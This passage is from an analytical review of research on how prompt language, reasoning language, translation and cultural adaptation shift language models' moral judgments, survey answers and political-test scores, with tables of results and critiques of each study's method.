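Suppose a model blames the narrator in 45 percent of stories when everything is in English, 42 percent when only the story is in Chinese, 38 percent when only the reasoning is in Chinese, and 36 percent when both are. The input effect is the average of the 3-point drop with English reasoning and the 2-point drop with Chinese reasoning, or 2.5 points. The reasoning effect is the average of the 7-point drop with English stories and the 6-point drop with Chinese stories, or 6.5 points.

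Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of blame on the Reddit stories by an average of 7.16 points, and changing the story's language shifted it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the average shifts were 6.88 and 3.34 points. The ratio of about two to one held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Google Translate, so it doesn't depend on one translator.

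The models nearly always reasoned in Chinese when told to, but some Chinese models kept reasoning in Chinese about Chinese stories when told to use English. Among the models that mostly followed the instruction, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell to 1.62. Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with milder verdicts, so length may explain part of the effect.

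On the Reddit stories, changing the story's language and changing the reasoning language reversed about equally many individual verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed more verdicts for seven of the nine models. Translation is therefore at least as important as reasoning language when comparing benchmarks item by item, even though it affects the total score less. This difference could be because reasoning in Chinese mostly makes verdicts more lenient, while translating the story makes some more lenient and others harsher, so that the changes cancel out in the average. Some reversals are probably noise, since almost any change to a prompt can change the verdict in a borderline case.

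These comparisons need no human answer key, and each holds the stories' content fixed. Comparing the Reddit set with the Chinese set is riskier because the stories themselves differ, and the researchers warn against it. The Reddit posts are first-person accounts, mostly of family conflicts. The Chinese dilemmas began as third-person multiple-choice questions, often about institutions, and the researchers had to rewrite them. Four models (Claude, Grok, GLM and GPT-OSS) reacted similarly to both kinds of language change on the Reddit stories but mainly to the story's language on the Chinese dilemmas. The researchers attribute this only to some difference between the datasets, which could include the rewriting, and not specifically to Chinese culture.

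### Rewriting dilemmas for local cultures

Translated dilemmas can also have their content adapted. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026) criticises existing multilingual moral benchmarks for translating English scenarios directly, and names UniMoral as an example. UniMoral's own account confirms this for the scenarios, but the criticism overlooks the judgments that Kumar and Jurgens collected in each language. It also does not apply to the whole field, since CIVICS took its statements from local documents.

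Their alternative, MCLASH, adapts CLASH, a set of 345 long English dilemmas about high-stakes situations. Qwen3-32B rewrote the dilemmas for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, but it mostly just translated them. The instructions were to replace all names with local ones and change events that would be unlikely in the new setting, while keeping the values in conflict and the level of detail. For Korean, an American technology company such as Amazon becomes Naver or Kakao. Native speakers then corrected the results using a checklist covering food, holidays, institutions, gestures, idioms and units of measurement.

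Some adaptations change more than names. The checklist's examples allow a dilemma about racism between Black and white people to become one about discrimination against ethnic minorities. The two versions may involve the same values but differ in how difficult or emotive they are.

The researchers dropped other dilemmas because they made no sense in a culture or because the model had adapted them badly. This removed 81 of the 345 dilemmas in Chinese, 68 in Hindi and 15 in Malay. The language versions therefore contain different sets of dilemmas, and a fair comparison would use only those kept in all six languages.

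MCLASH also avoids the question of whose judgment is correct. Each dilemma comes with descriptions of invented characters, and the model has to say whether a character would find an action acceptable. In one English example, a fire chief in Oregon has let firefighters keep the wood from trees they cut down, and the model must say whether a character would find punishing the chief acceptable. That character values both ethical conduct in public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". Qwen3-4B answered yes. This kind of test measures whether a model can apply someone else's stated values, not which values the model favours or whether it agrees with people in Korea.

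English still led after the adaptation. These are the F1 scores, here out of 100, of the three models before any special prompting or training:

| Model | English | Spanish | Malay | Chinese | Korean | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.7 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 57.7 | 51.2 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 57.7 | 45.5 | 72.2 | 62.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 69.8 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 53.2 |

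American content left in the dilemmas is therefore unlikely to fully explain why models do better in English. It is unclear how much the adaptation helped, because Lee and colleagues compared prompting and training methods only on the adapted dilemmas. They also tested the same models on a translated MoralExceptQA, where the gap between English and Hindi was smaller for all three models. But those scenarios are short and have only two possible answers, so the difference may have nothing to do with adaptation.

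Much of the variation in the table comes from how readily a model answers "ambiguous". Qwen3-8B in Malay got 90 percent of the ambiguous cases right but only 33 percent of the clear ones, while Qwen3-4B in Chinese got 6 percent of the ambiguous cases and 90 percent of the clear ones. These look like response styles, and they depend on the combination of model and language rather than on culture. Even within Malay the two models differed, since Qwen3-4B did far better on clear cases than on ambiguous ones.

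The language the models reasoned in affected scores here too. The scores in the table come from runs that required the models to reason in the language of the dilemma. Without that requirement, Qwen3-4B reasoned mostly in a different language from the dilemma's, except in Chinese, and scored 52.3 in Hindi instead of 45.7. That difference accounts for about a quarter of its 25-point gap between English and Hindi. Farid and colleagues also had models reason in each language, which may have widened their gaps in the same way.

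The paper's main proposal, MET, has a model pick relevant ideas from a list of 37 moral theories and reasoning strategies before it answers. With additional training, this raised MCLASH scores by an average of 3.7 points. Contractarianism, which judges an action by whether everyone affected could agree to it, helped particularly in Korean and Chinese, and Lee and colleagues connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But the correct answers depend on the invented characters, not on Korean or Chinese judges, so a prompt that raises the score has helped the model work out a character's priorities. That is weak evidence about how people in either country reason.

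### Which design isolates what

The next table shows what changes when each test moves from one language to another.

| Test | Wording | Cultural content | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, translated | changes | stays | stay |
| UniMoral | changes | stays | change |
| Two-by-two study, within one set | changes | stays | not needed |
| MCLASH | changes | changes | replaced by characters |
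| Japanese study | changes separately | changes together with judgments | change together with content |

The two-by-two study comes closest to isolating the effect of language, because it varies the language of the story separately from the language of the reasoning. But the effect it measures for the story's language combines the general effect of reading Chinese with the faults of a particular translation. Comparing two translations of the same stories into the same language would isolate the effect of wording, and the rerun with Google Translate partly does this.

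No study in this section isolates the effect of cultural content. That would require a direct translation and an adapted version of the same dilemmas, in the same language and scored against the same answers. Lee and colleagues already have most of the material. They could directly translate the 317 English situations that were kept in the Korean version, give the direct and adapted versions to the same models, and compare the scores.

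UniMoral's existing data could isolate the effect of human judgments on scores. The same 194 dilemmas have majority choices from speakers of all six languages, so a model's Hindi answers can be scored against both the Hindi speakers' choices and the English speakers' choices. The text and the model's answers stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the judgments. If the Hindi answers matched English speakers better, that would suggest the model applies English speakers' judgments when answering in Hindi. If they matched both groups equally badly, the problem would more likely be the translation, the answer format or the model's ability in Hindi.

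None of these tests includes dilemmas that Hindi speakers came up with. The Hindi annotators gave their own answers, but the questions originally came from American psychology or Reddit.

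## European Values Study questions put to models in eight languages

Machine translation systems or language models translated most of the dilemmas in the multilingual moral tests, so translation errors could explain part of any gap between languages. International surveys already have human translations of their questions, because people in each country answer in their own language. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) takes its translated questions from the European Values Study, which asks people across Europe about work, family, politics and the environment.

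The paper sets out two hypotheses. The polyglot hypothesis is that a model gives the same answer in every language, like one person who speaks all of them. The multitude hypothesis is that the answer depends on the language, as if the model contained a separate monolingual model for each language.

### Matching 142 questions

The translations came from an existing corpus of 306 survey questionnaires. Labat and colleagues chose 172 questions about values and beliefs from the 2017 British version, leaving out factual ones about topics such as age and occupation.

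The corpus contained many wrongly matched texts. For example, the English file repeats "Please indicate how much confidence you have in…" before every institution, while the Portuguese file gives this instruction only once. As a result, the English instruction for the United Nations was paired with the organisation's Portuguese name, and its English name was left unmatched.

To fix this, the researchers accepted a pair of texts if it appeared at least twice in the files for the same country and language. Otherwise, they used LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, to find the closest match, and checked the texts by hand if the similarity was below 0.65. This produced the Multilingual European Value Survey, which has 142 questions matched in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

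Automatic matching can still be wrong, but it selects only from translations that people wrote. Some of these translations come from earlier rounds of the survey because the 2017 files lacked them, so their wording may differ slightly from what respondents saw in 2017.

### 5,760 versions of each question

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can change with details that shouldn't matter. The researchers varied three of these: the order of the five answers (120 orders), the type of symbol labelling them (two types), and the last character of the prompt (a colon, a space or a new line). With eight languages, this makes 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 versions of each question. The researchers counted the symbol to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

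Thirty-two open-weight models answered ten questions in every version. They came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral Nemo, Gemma 2, Aya, EuroLLM and Salamandra families. Consistency was measured as plurality agreement, the share of a model's answers to a question that match its most common answer. Choosing at random among five options gives an agreement of about 20 percent.

Only seven models averaged more than 40 percent, all of them instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). These seven then answered 14 more questions, for a total of 24, all with five-point scales. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the most consistent at 59.27 percent, just ahead of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct at 58.75 percent.

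Even the best model departed from its usual answer about 40 percent of the time. Some of these departures were small, such as "agree" instead of "agree strongly". Merging the scale into agree, neutral and disagree raised the share of Llama's answers that matched its usual one to 77.38 percent. The paper gives a random baseline of 35 percent for the merged scale, but 40 percent seems more accurate, since two of the five original options count as agreeing and two as disagreeing.

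The screening also removed every EuroLLM and Salamandra model, although both families focus on European languages. The seven that remained are Llama, Qwen and Mistral models from 2024, which are much less capable than today's leading models.

### Comparing language with answer order

Plurality agreement can't distinguish between a model whose answers differ across languages and one whose answers vary within each language. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in half of its answers and disagrees in the other half. Plurality agreement is 50 percent whether the model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, or gives both answers in all eight.

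Labat and colleagues separated such cases with mutual information, which is based on entropy. Entropy, H, measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 1 if it splits evenly between two answers, and 2.32 if it uses all five equally. With R as the answer and L as the language:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R | L) is the average entropy that remains once the language is known. For the model whose answer depends only on the language, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. For the model whose answers vary within every language, entropy stays at 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

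The researchers calculated the same quantity for answer order, symbol type and final character. The last two had little influence, at most 0.032 bits on average. These are the averages over the 24 questions for language and order:

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Language, bits | Order, bits | Language, normalised | Order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
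| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.059 |

When influence was measured in bits, order had more than language in four of the seven models. After normalisation, language had more influence in all seven, and Labat and colleagues base their conclusion on the normalised results. They normalise because there are 120 orders but only eight languages. Each order has 48 answers, and groups that small differ by chance, which makes order look more informative than it is.

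However, the published figures fit a formula that divides by the average of the answers' entropy and the variable's own entropy. The variable's entropy is 6.9 bits for order and 3 bits for language, so the formula lowers the figure for order more, whether or not chance inflated it. A rough estimate of the chance effect is up to 0.06 bits for order and less than 0.01 bits for language. Subtracting it would probably still leave language ahead in every model, but not by the factor of about two that the normalised figures suggest. Language seems to affect the answers somewhat more than the order of the answer options, which should have no effect.

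Language alone explains a small part of the variation in the models' answers. Llama 3.1 70B's answers have an average entropy of 1.49 bits, and knowing the language reduces it by about 13 percent. The reduction is about 20 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, the model most affected by language.

On the ten screening questions, instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 70B's answers depend less on answer order and more on language. The effect of order fell from 0.93 bits to 0.20, while the effect of language rose from 0.015 to 0.24. Tuning may have created the differences between languages, or the untuned model may have responded too little to the content of the questions for existing differences to show.

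### Agreement on discrimination, division over work and family

The effect of language varied greatly between questions. In all eight languages, all seven models most often disagreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. They also most often agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and that they would give part of their income to prevent pollution. The only exception for each of these two statements was a neutral result from Qwen2.5 7B in one language.

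Four statements drew the most language-specific answers. The figures are averages over the seven models on the merged scale, where the maximum is 1.58 bits.

| Statement | Mutual information with language |
|---|---|
| To fully develop your talents, you need to have a job | 0.56 |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 |
| Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time | 0.39 |
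| It is a duty to society to have children | 0.38 |

Labat and colleagues suggest that training meant to make models harmless has settled their answers on discrimination and the environment, but not on work ethic or family duties. This is plausible, but they didn't compare different kinds of training. Their discussion lists hiring priority for a country's own citizens as a divisive topic, but gives it the number of the question about men and women, which drew the most uniform answers.

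The paper describes the models as split between languages but consistent within each one, which is too strong for at least two of the four statements. On putting work first and on having children, the models' answers had an average entropy of about 1.35 bits, so language accounts for less than a third of the variation. Much of the rest comes from inconsistent answers within the same language.

On these results, a model can answer one question consistently across languages but give answers that vary by language on another. The study doesn't compare the models' answers with those of survey respondents, so it can't show whether a model's answers in Czech resemble those of Czechs.

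### Prompt language compared with a stated nationality

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared models with people in 11 countries. They used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire. Where official translations existed, they adapted them into prompts, and first-language speakers corrected the prompts. Ten models answered the questions between November 2024 and April 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and a Qwen model.

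The main comparison used three kinds of prompt. The first was in the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". The second was also in the local language but asked for the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person. The third was in English and asked for the same Turkish perspective.

| Prompt | Variation between countries | Match on single questions | Match with the country's overall profile |
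|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, nationality | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, nationality | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the World Values Survey questions. Human answers had a variation of 0.21. The other two columns show average correlations with human answers on the 23 questions that varied enough to compare. The match on single questions measures whether a model's answers rise and fall between countries as people's do. The profile match compares the model's pattern of answers across all the questions with people's, one country at a time.

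Changing the prompt language shifted the models' answers almost as much as naming a nationality did, but the shifts corresponded less closely to real differences between people in those countries. When the prompts were in Russian and mentioned no nationality, the models' answers correlated at 0.23 with Russians' answers and at 0.76 with Germans'. On average, the models' answers matched Russians' answers better when the prompts were in the other languages than when they were in Russian. In all conditions, the models' answers were closest to those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

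Answers to some questions did follow the expected pattern. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), the models rated religion at 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese. Egyptian respondents rated it at 1.03 and Chinese respondents at 3.25. DeepSeek, however, rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.5) than in Chinese (3.0).

The English prompts with a nationality avoid translation because only the nationality changes between them. However, they test how well a model can imitate, for example, a Turkish respondent in English, rather than the values it would express to a Turkish user.

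Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also tried prompts without any perspective, and found that models switched between answering as a person and as an AI. Asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes said "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI doesn't need leisure. They left these prompts out of the main analysis. The same switching could affect the European Values Study results, since a statement about giving up part of "my income" hardly applies to a model. Labat and colleagues recorded only the most probable symbol, so they wouldn't have seen the switching.

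### Moral judgments compared with national surveys

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, kept the official survey wording and covered far more countries, but tested only GPT-4o-mini. The model rated 13 actions, including tax cheating, divorce, euthanasia and political violence, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers averaged ten replies per question in each language. For countries with several languages, they weighted these averages by each language's share of the survey interviews, so Switzerland's score is about 70 percent German, 25 percent French and 5 percent Italian.

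The model's answers varied between languages and matched national opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers on tax cheating and bribery were disapproving almost everywhere, and more strongly so than people's. On political violence, which people in most countries firmly reject, its answers were more permissive and varied more between countries.

On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers stayed close to the range found in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. The paper describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, which is inconsistent with its report that people in WEIRD countries are more accepting. If the model resembles them, it should be more permissive than people elsewhere.

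Vicario and colleagues conclude that WEIRD and other countries are closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. Part of this follows from the method, because the model has only one set of answers per language. Mexico and Peru, where all interviews were in Spanish, get identical scores, and Spain's are nearly the same. The English answers make up 86 percent of Kenya's score, so it can't be far from Britain's. Repeating the comparison only for pairs of countries that share no language would show how much of the convergence comes from the model.

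### When averages match but patterns don't

Both of these studies compare models with average human answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický argues that a close match between averages can be misleading. He gave 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech to LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered the whole questionnaire many times, each time in a single conversation, which he treated as one respondent.

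How closely a model's answers matched people's depended heavily on the set-up. With all answers rescaled from 0 to 1, Mistral's average squared difference from American opinion was 0.022 when it reasoned first and the program sampled among likely words, about the size of the gaps between Western countries. When the program always took the most probable word instead, the difference rose to 0.188. By comparison, the largest gap between any two of the six countries in the study was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

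Libovický also looked at how answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the average answer to both questions but show no correlation between them, or a much stronger one than people show. He correlated the answers to every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across conversations for the model, and calculated the distance between the two sets of correlations.

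Between countries, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For Mistral, it was 1.62 in the set-up that matched American averages so well, and the model's answers correlated more strongly with one another than people's did. Part of this may come from the procedure, because a model that can see its earlier answers may give later answers that are consistent with them. Repeated conversations with one model also aren't much like interviews with people of different ages and backgrounds.

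The result still matters for any score that combines several questions. Averaging answers into one score for tradition, for example, makes sense only if the answers correlate roughly as the scale assumes, and matching national averages doesn't show that they do.

### What human translation rules out

Using the survey's own translations makes crude errors and awkward phrasing less likely causes of the differences that Labat and colleagues found.

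Subtler shifts in meaning remain possible. The World Values Survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. According to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, the official German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside a formal or marital relationship. A model with a single view of sexual morality could reasonably answer these versions differently. When a study compares a model with respondents who read the same translation, as Vicario and colleagues did, both answer the same question. When a study compares the model's own answers across languages, the questions may differ in meaning. Survey researchers have to test separately whether people in different countries understand the questions alike.

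Five of the 24 European Values Study questions also change their subject on purpose, naming Britain or British people in the English version and referring to the other versions' own countries in those versions. A model's answers can therefore show more concern about immigrants in one country than in another without being inconsistent. This doesn't apply to the four most divisive statements, which name no country.

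The translated answer options may also differ in strength, since "agree strongly" could become a milder phrase in one language than in another. Merging the options into agree, neutral and disagree removes much of this problem, and answers to the four statements still differed by language on the merged scale. But a model might also be more likely to choose "neutral" in some languages, whatever the statement.

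The design's biggest limitation is that it uses only one wording of each question per language, so the effect of asking in Czech can't be separated from the effect of the particular Czech wording. Wording may matter a good deal, since one of Qwen-2.5's gaps between languages reversed when the Political Compass Test was retranslated. Labat and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test paraphrases.

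The researchers may already have some of the material for such a test. Their source corpus contains 24 national versions of the European Values Study in these eight languages, so several languages must have more than one version, but they used only one per language. Where two versions in the same language word a question differently, they could put both to the same models. If the answers about caring for a sick parent differed as much between those two versions as between Czech and French, wording alone would be enough to explain the difference between languages. If they differed much less, the language itself would be the more likely cause.

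## Two tests of whether model rankings hold across languages

The European Values Study comparison did not test the same models on two wordings of the same question within one language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* did so with the Political Compass Test, using two Spanish and two French versions. It also examined whether a model that ranks to the left of another in English still does so in Spanish or French. The order reversed for 40 to 50 percent of the model pairs.

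*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compared model rankings in English and Russian and found that they largely held. If rankings hold across languages, a company choosing a model for Russian users can learn something from an English test, even if the scores themselves differ between the two languages.

### Five models on the Political Compass

The Political Compass study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. It gave the models each of the 62 statements in a separate conversation, with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The models took the test four times per language, with some randomness in the answers. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis, where lower scores are further left, and 43 count towards the social axis, where lower scores are more libertarian.

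Each answer has a weight on its axis, and the study calculates the shift between two languages statement by statement:

shift = (1/c) · Σ (weight of the Spanish answer − weight of the English answer)

The weights are averages over the four runs, and dividing the sum by c (8 for the economic axis, 19.5 for the social one) converts it to compass points. If a model's Spanish answer to one economic statement weighs 4 more than its English answer, and its other answers match, the shift is 4/8, or 0.5 points. A statement with no valid answer in one language is excluded from both, so missing answers can't create a shift by themselves.

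The researchers then checked whether each shift depended on a few statements. For the economic axis, they drew 18 statements at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shift. They did this 10,000 times. A shift counted as robust if at least the middle 90 percent of the results fell on one side of zero. A shift caused entirely by one statement would fail, because about 36 percent of the draws would miss that statement and show no shift. Thirteen of the 30 shifts met the standard.

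These are the scores on the official versions of the test:

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, English | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
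| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

GPT-3.5 moved furthest, from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French on the economic axis. Qwen-2.5 was nearly stable and had no robust shift.

GPT-3.5's centrist scores in French may not reflect centrist views. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), who tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, warn that scores near zero can also come from answers that ignore the content of the statements. Pure guessing is unlikely here, because they estimate that it would give the social score a variance of 1.54, whereas GPT-3.5's French score had a variance of 0.014 over the four runs. GPT-3.5 could still have a fixed preference for certain answer options. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 didn't show the same rightward shift, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

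### Near ties and real reversals

The five models form ten pairs. In Spanish, four pairs reversed their English order on the economic axis and four on the social axis. In French, four reversed on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Random orders would reverse five on average.

Some of these models were almost tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were 0.064 points apart on the English social axis. In Spanish, the four models other than GPT-3.5 fell within 0.31 points of one another on that axis, so their order means little. The order of nearly tied models can also stay the same across languages by chance. The three OpenAI models kept the same order on the economic axis in all three languages, although only 0.06 points separated them in English.

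Other reversals are harder to dismiss. Mistral Large was the furthest right of the five models on the economic axis in English and the furthest left in Spanish. This change accounts for all four economic reversals in Spanish, since the other four models kept their order. GPT-3.5 had much larger shifts but was involved in only two of the 17 reversals, because its English scores were already near the right or authoritarian end of the group and mostly shifted further in the same direction.

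### A second translation and a rewording

When DeepL's translations replaced the official Spanish and French versions, 12 of the 13 robust shifts kept their sign and remained robust. The exception, Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish, shrank from −1.72 to −1.19 and was no longer robust. Six other shifts became robust.

The shifts under the two sets of translations correlated at 0.94 or higher, but GPT-3.5's large shifts in French and Spanish raised those correlations. Based on the published figures, the correlations for economic shifts from English fall to 0.79 in Spanish and 0.85 in French without that model.

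Errors in the official translations are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, since two independent translations wouldn't usually contain the same mistakes. The researchers also checked the official Spanish version for changes of meaning and flagged ten statements. Removing those ten didn't change the sign of any robust shift between English and Spanish.

But the check can't separate the effects of language from the effects of translation. Both Spanish versions were translated from the same English statements, so a political term with no close Spanish equivalent could affect both in the same way. English is also always the source language, and a questionnaire written in Spanish and translated into English would test whether the same shifts still appear.

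Rewording the test had effects as large as changing its language. The researchers used DeepL to translate each version into German and back, which changed the wording of 53 of the 62 English statements. Within English, this moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, compared with an average economic shift of 0.8 points between the official English and Spanish versions. Between the reworded versions, GPT-3.5 no longer shifted right in Spanish, and four of the five models had a robust leftward shift, at least partly because the English scores had moved. The retranslation may have changed some meanings, and the researchers ran the versions in separate sessions, but attributing a shift of one or two points to language would still be risky.

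The choice of questionnaire mattered too. On the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all had robust leftward economic shifts in Spanish. Of the three, only Mistral Large had also shown one on the official Political Compass.

### Other political tests across languages

Larger studies of the Political Compass also find differences between languages, but translation is harder to rule out as the cause. In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) used Google Translate to put the test into 33 languages and gave it to 15 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They measured how far each model's results lay from its own average position. The mean distance was 3.15 points when the language changed, compared with 1.24 when the prompts stayed in English and assigned the model different nationalities.

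Part of the larger figure probably comes from poor translations or the models' weak language skills. All the models answered "strongly disagree" to every statement in Thai, which Helwe and colleagues say could be due to the translation. The average position across languages was also closer to the centre than the average across nationalities, as one would expect if some answers did not depend on the statements' content.

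Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the official versions in 14 languages. They tested seven models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, and three of Qwen 3. On the social axis, the number of language pairs that differed significantly ranged from 16 of 91 for Qwen 3 8B to 53 for Aya Expanse 32B. The researchers varied the instructions in 11 ways but kept the statements the same, so a mistranslated statement would appear in all 11 runs and look like a stable political difference.

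English answers tended to be the most left-wing and libertarian in that study. But in *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which covers over 30 languages, models gave slightly more conservative economic answers in English than in other European languages, according to the summary in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The two studies tested different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to doubt that any language pushes all models in one direction.

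*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found few differences between languages. The study used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. From 15 models, it selected the six whose answers were most consistent when the prompt changed: GPT-3.5-turbo, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R 35B, Aya 23 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 3B. Overall political leaning didn't differ significantly between English and any other language. Some differences appeared on single issues, such as more support for environmental protection in German, Italian and Spanish.

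They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 towards left-wing or right-wing views, using only English party manifestos. The models' answers shifted in all five languages, which suggests the opinions weren't stored separately for each language.

In French, GPT-3.5 moved nearly five points on the Political Compass but showed no comparable change here. One possible reason is that Weeber and colleagues reduced every answer to agree or disagree, which removes differences in how readily a model says "strongly". They also averaged over many statements and prompts. On the Political Compass, only 18 statements determine the economic score, and Debevc and colleagues estimate that moving from one extreme answer to the other on one of them changes the score by 1.11 points on average.

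### Everyday scenarios in English and Russian

GYROval measures values through short scenarios instead of political statements. A scenario might ask whether a father should let his daughter choose her own degree or insist on medicine. Both options are meant to be defensible. Half of the 224 scenarios are on an axis from obedient to emancipative values, and half are on an axis from sacred to secular values. Both axes come from research based on the World Values Survey. The score is the share of answers on the emancipative or secular side.

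Didenko and colleagues gave the English version to 20 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They also gave 11 of the 20 a Russian translation: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 Max, A-vibe, Alice AI LLM, GigaChat 2 Max and Pro, T-Lite, T-Pro, YandexGPT and YandexGPT Lite.

The English and Russian rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.951 on the emancipative axis and 0.895 on the secular one. Two random rankings would have an average W of 0.50 rather than 0, but only about 5 percent of random pairs would exceed 0.764, so the agreement is well above chance. Some models still changed rank between languages. Repeated runs in one language gave virtually the same ranking, so these changes aren't just random variation in the answers.

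In Russian, ten of the 11 models gave more emancipative answers and seven gave more secular ones. The average absolute change was 2.9 percentage points on the emancipative axis and 3.6 on the secular axis. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest change, at 7.1 points. When the researchers treated each scenario as one observation, none of the 22 changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. When they counted every repeated answer as a separate observation, 11 changes were significant, but the repeats were almost identical and added little evidence.

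The model's role mattered much more than the language. Models chose the emancipative or secular answer in 57 percent of cases when they acted as an agent and in 80 percent when they judged someone else's behaviour. Each role had its own scenarios, however, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of that gap.

### A stable ranking could come from the answer order

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the GYROval scenarios in English, and three experts screened them. The Russian version is a translation of these scenarios, and one Russian item has only 31 percent as many words as its English original. Few items differ this much in length, so the overall effect is probably small.

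The order of the options is a bigger problem. The counted answer (the emancipative or secular one) came second in 129 of the 141 items where a word-based check could identify its position, and the main test never changed the order. A model that tends to pick the second option would score high in both English and Russian, so this tendency could make the ranking stable whatever the models' values. The second option was also longer on average and more cautiously worded, which some models may prefer.

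Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot with the order reversed found no substantial effect, but their records don't include the size of the effect or the models tested. They plan to rerun part of the test with both orders. If the ranking holds in English and Russian after averaging over both orders, this objection will largely be resolved.

GYROval also has no human baseline. Having bilingual people answer both versions could show whether the translation makes one option more attractive. Without that comparison, a three-point shift could come from the models or from the Russian text.

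The 11 models are also less varied than one might expect from a group that size. Eight came from Russian developers, and two, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers to every usable English scenario.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Political Compass study counted reversed pairs, while GYROval used Kendall's W. W is also low when calculated from the Political Compass scores, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the disagreement. The next table compares each ranking with the English one. It also shows the average gap between two models in English and the average size of the shift when the language changed.

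| Test and second language | Kendall's W | Average gap between models | Average shift | Shift divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass economic, Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Political Compass economic, French | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.81 | 3.2 |
| Political Compass social, Spanish | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Political Compass social, French | 0.55 | 1.04 | 2.02 | 1.9 |
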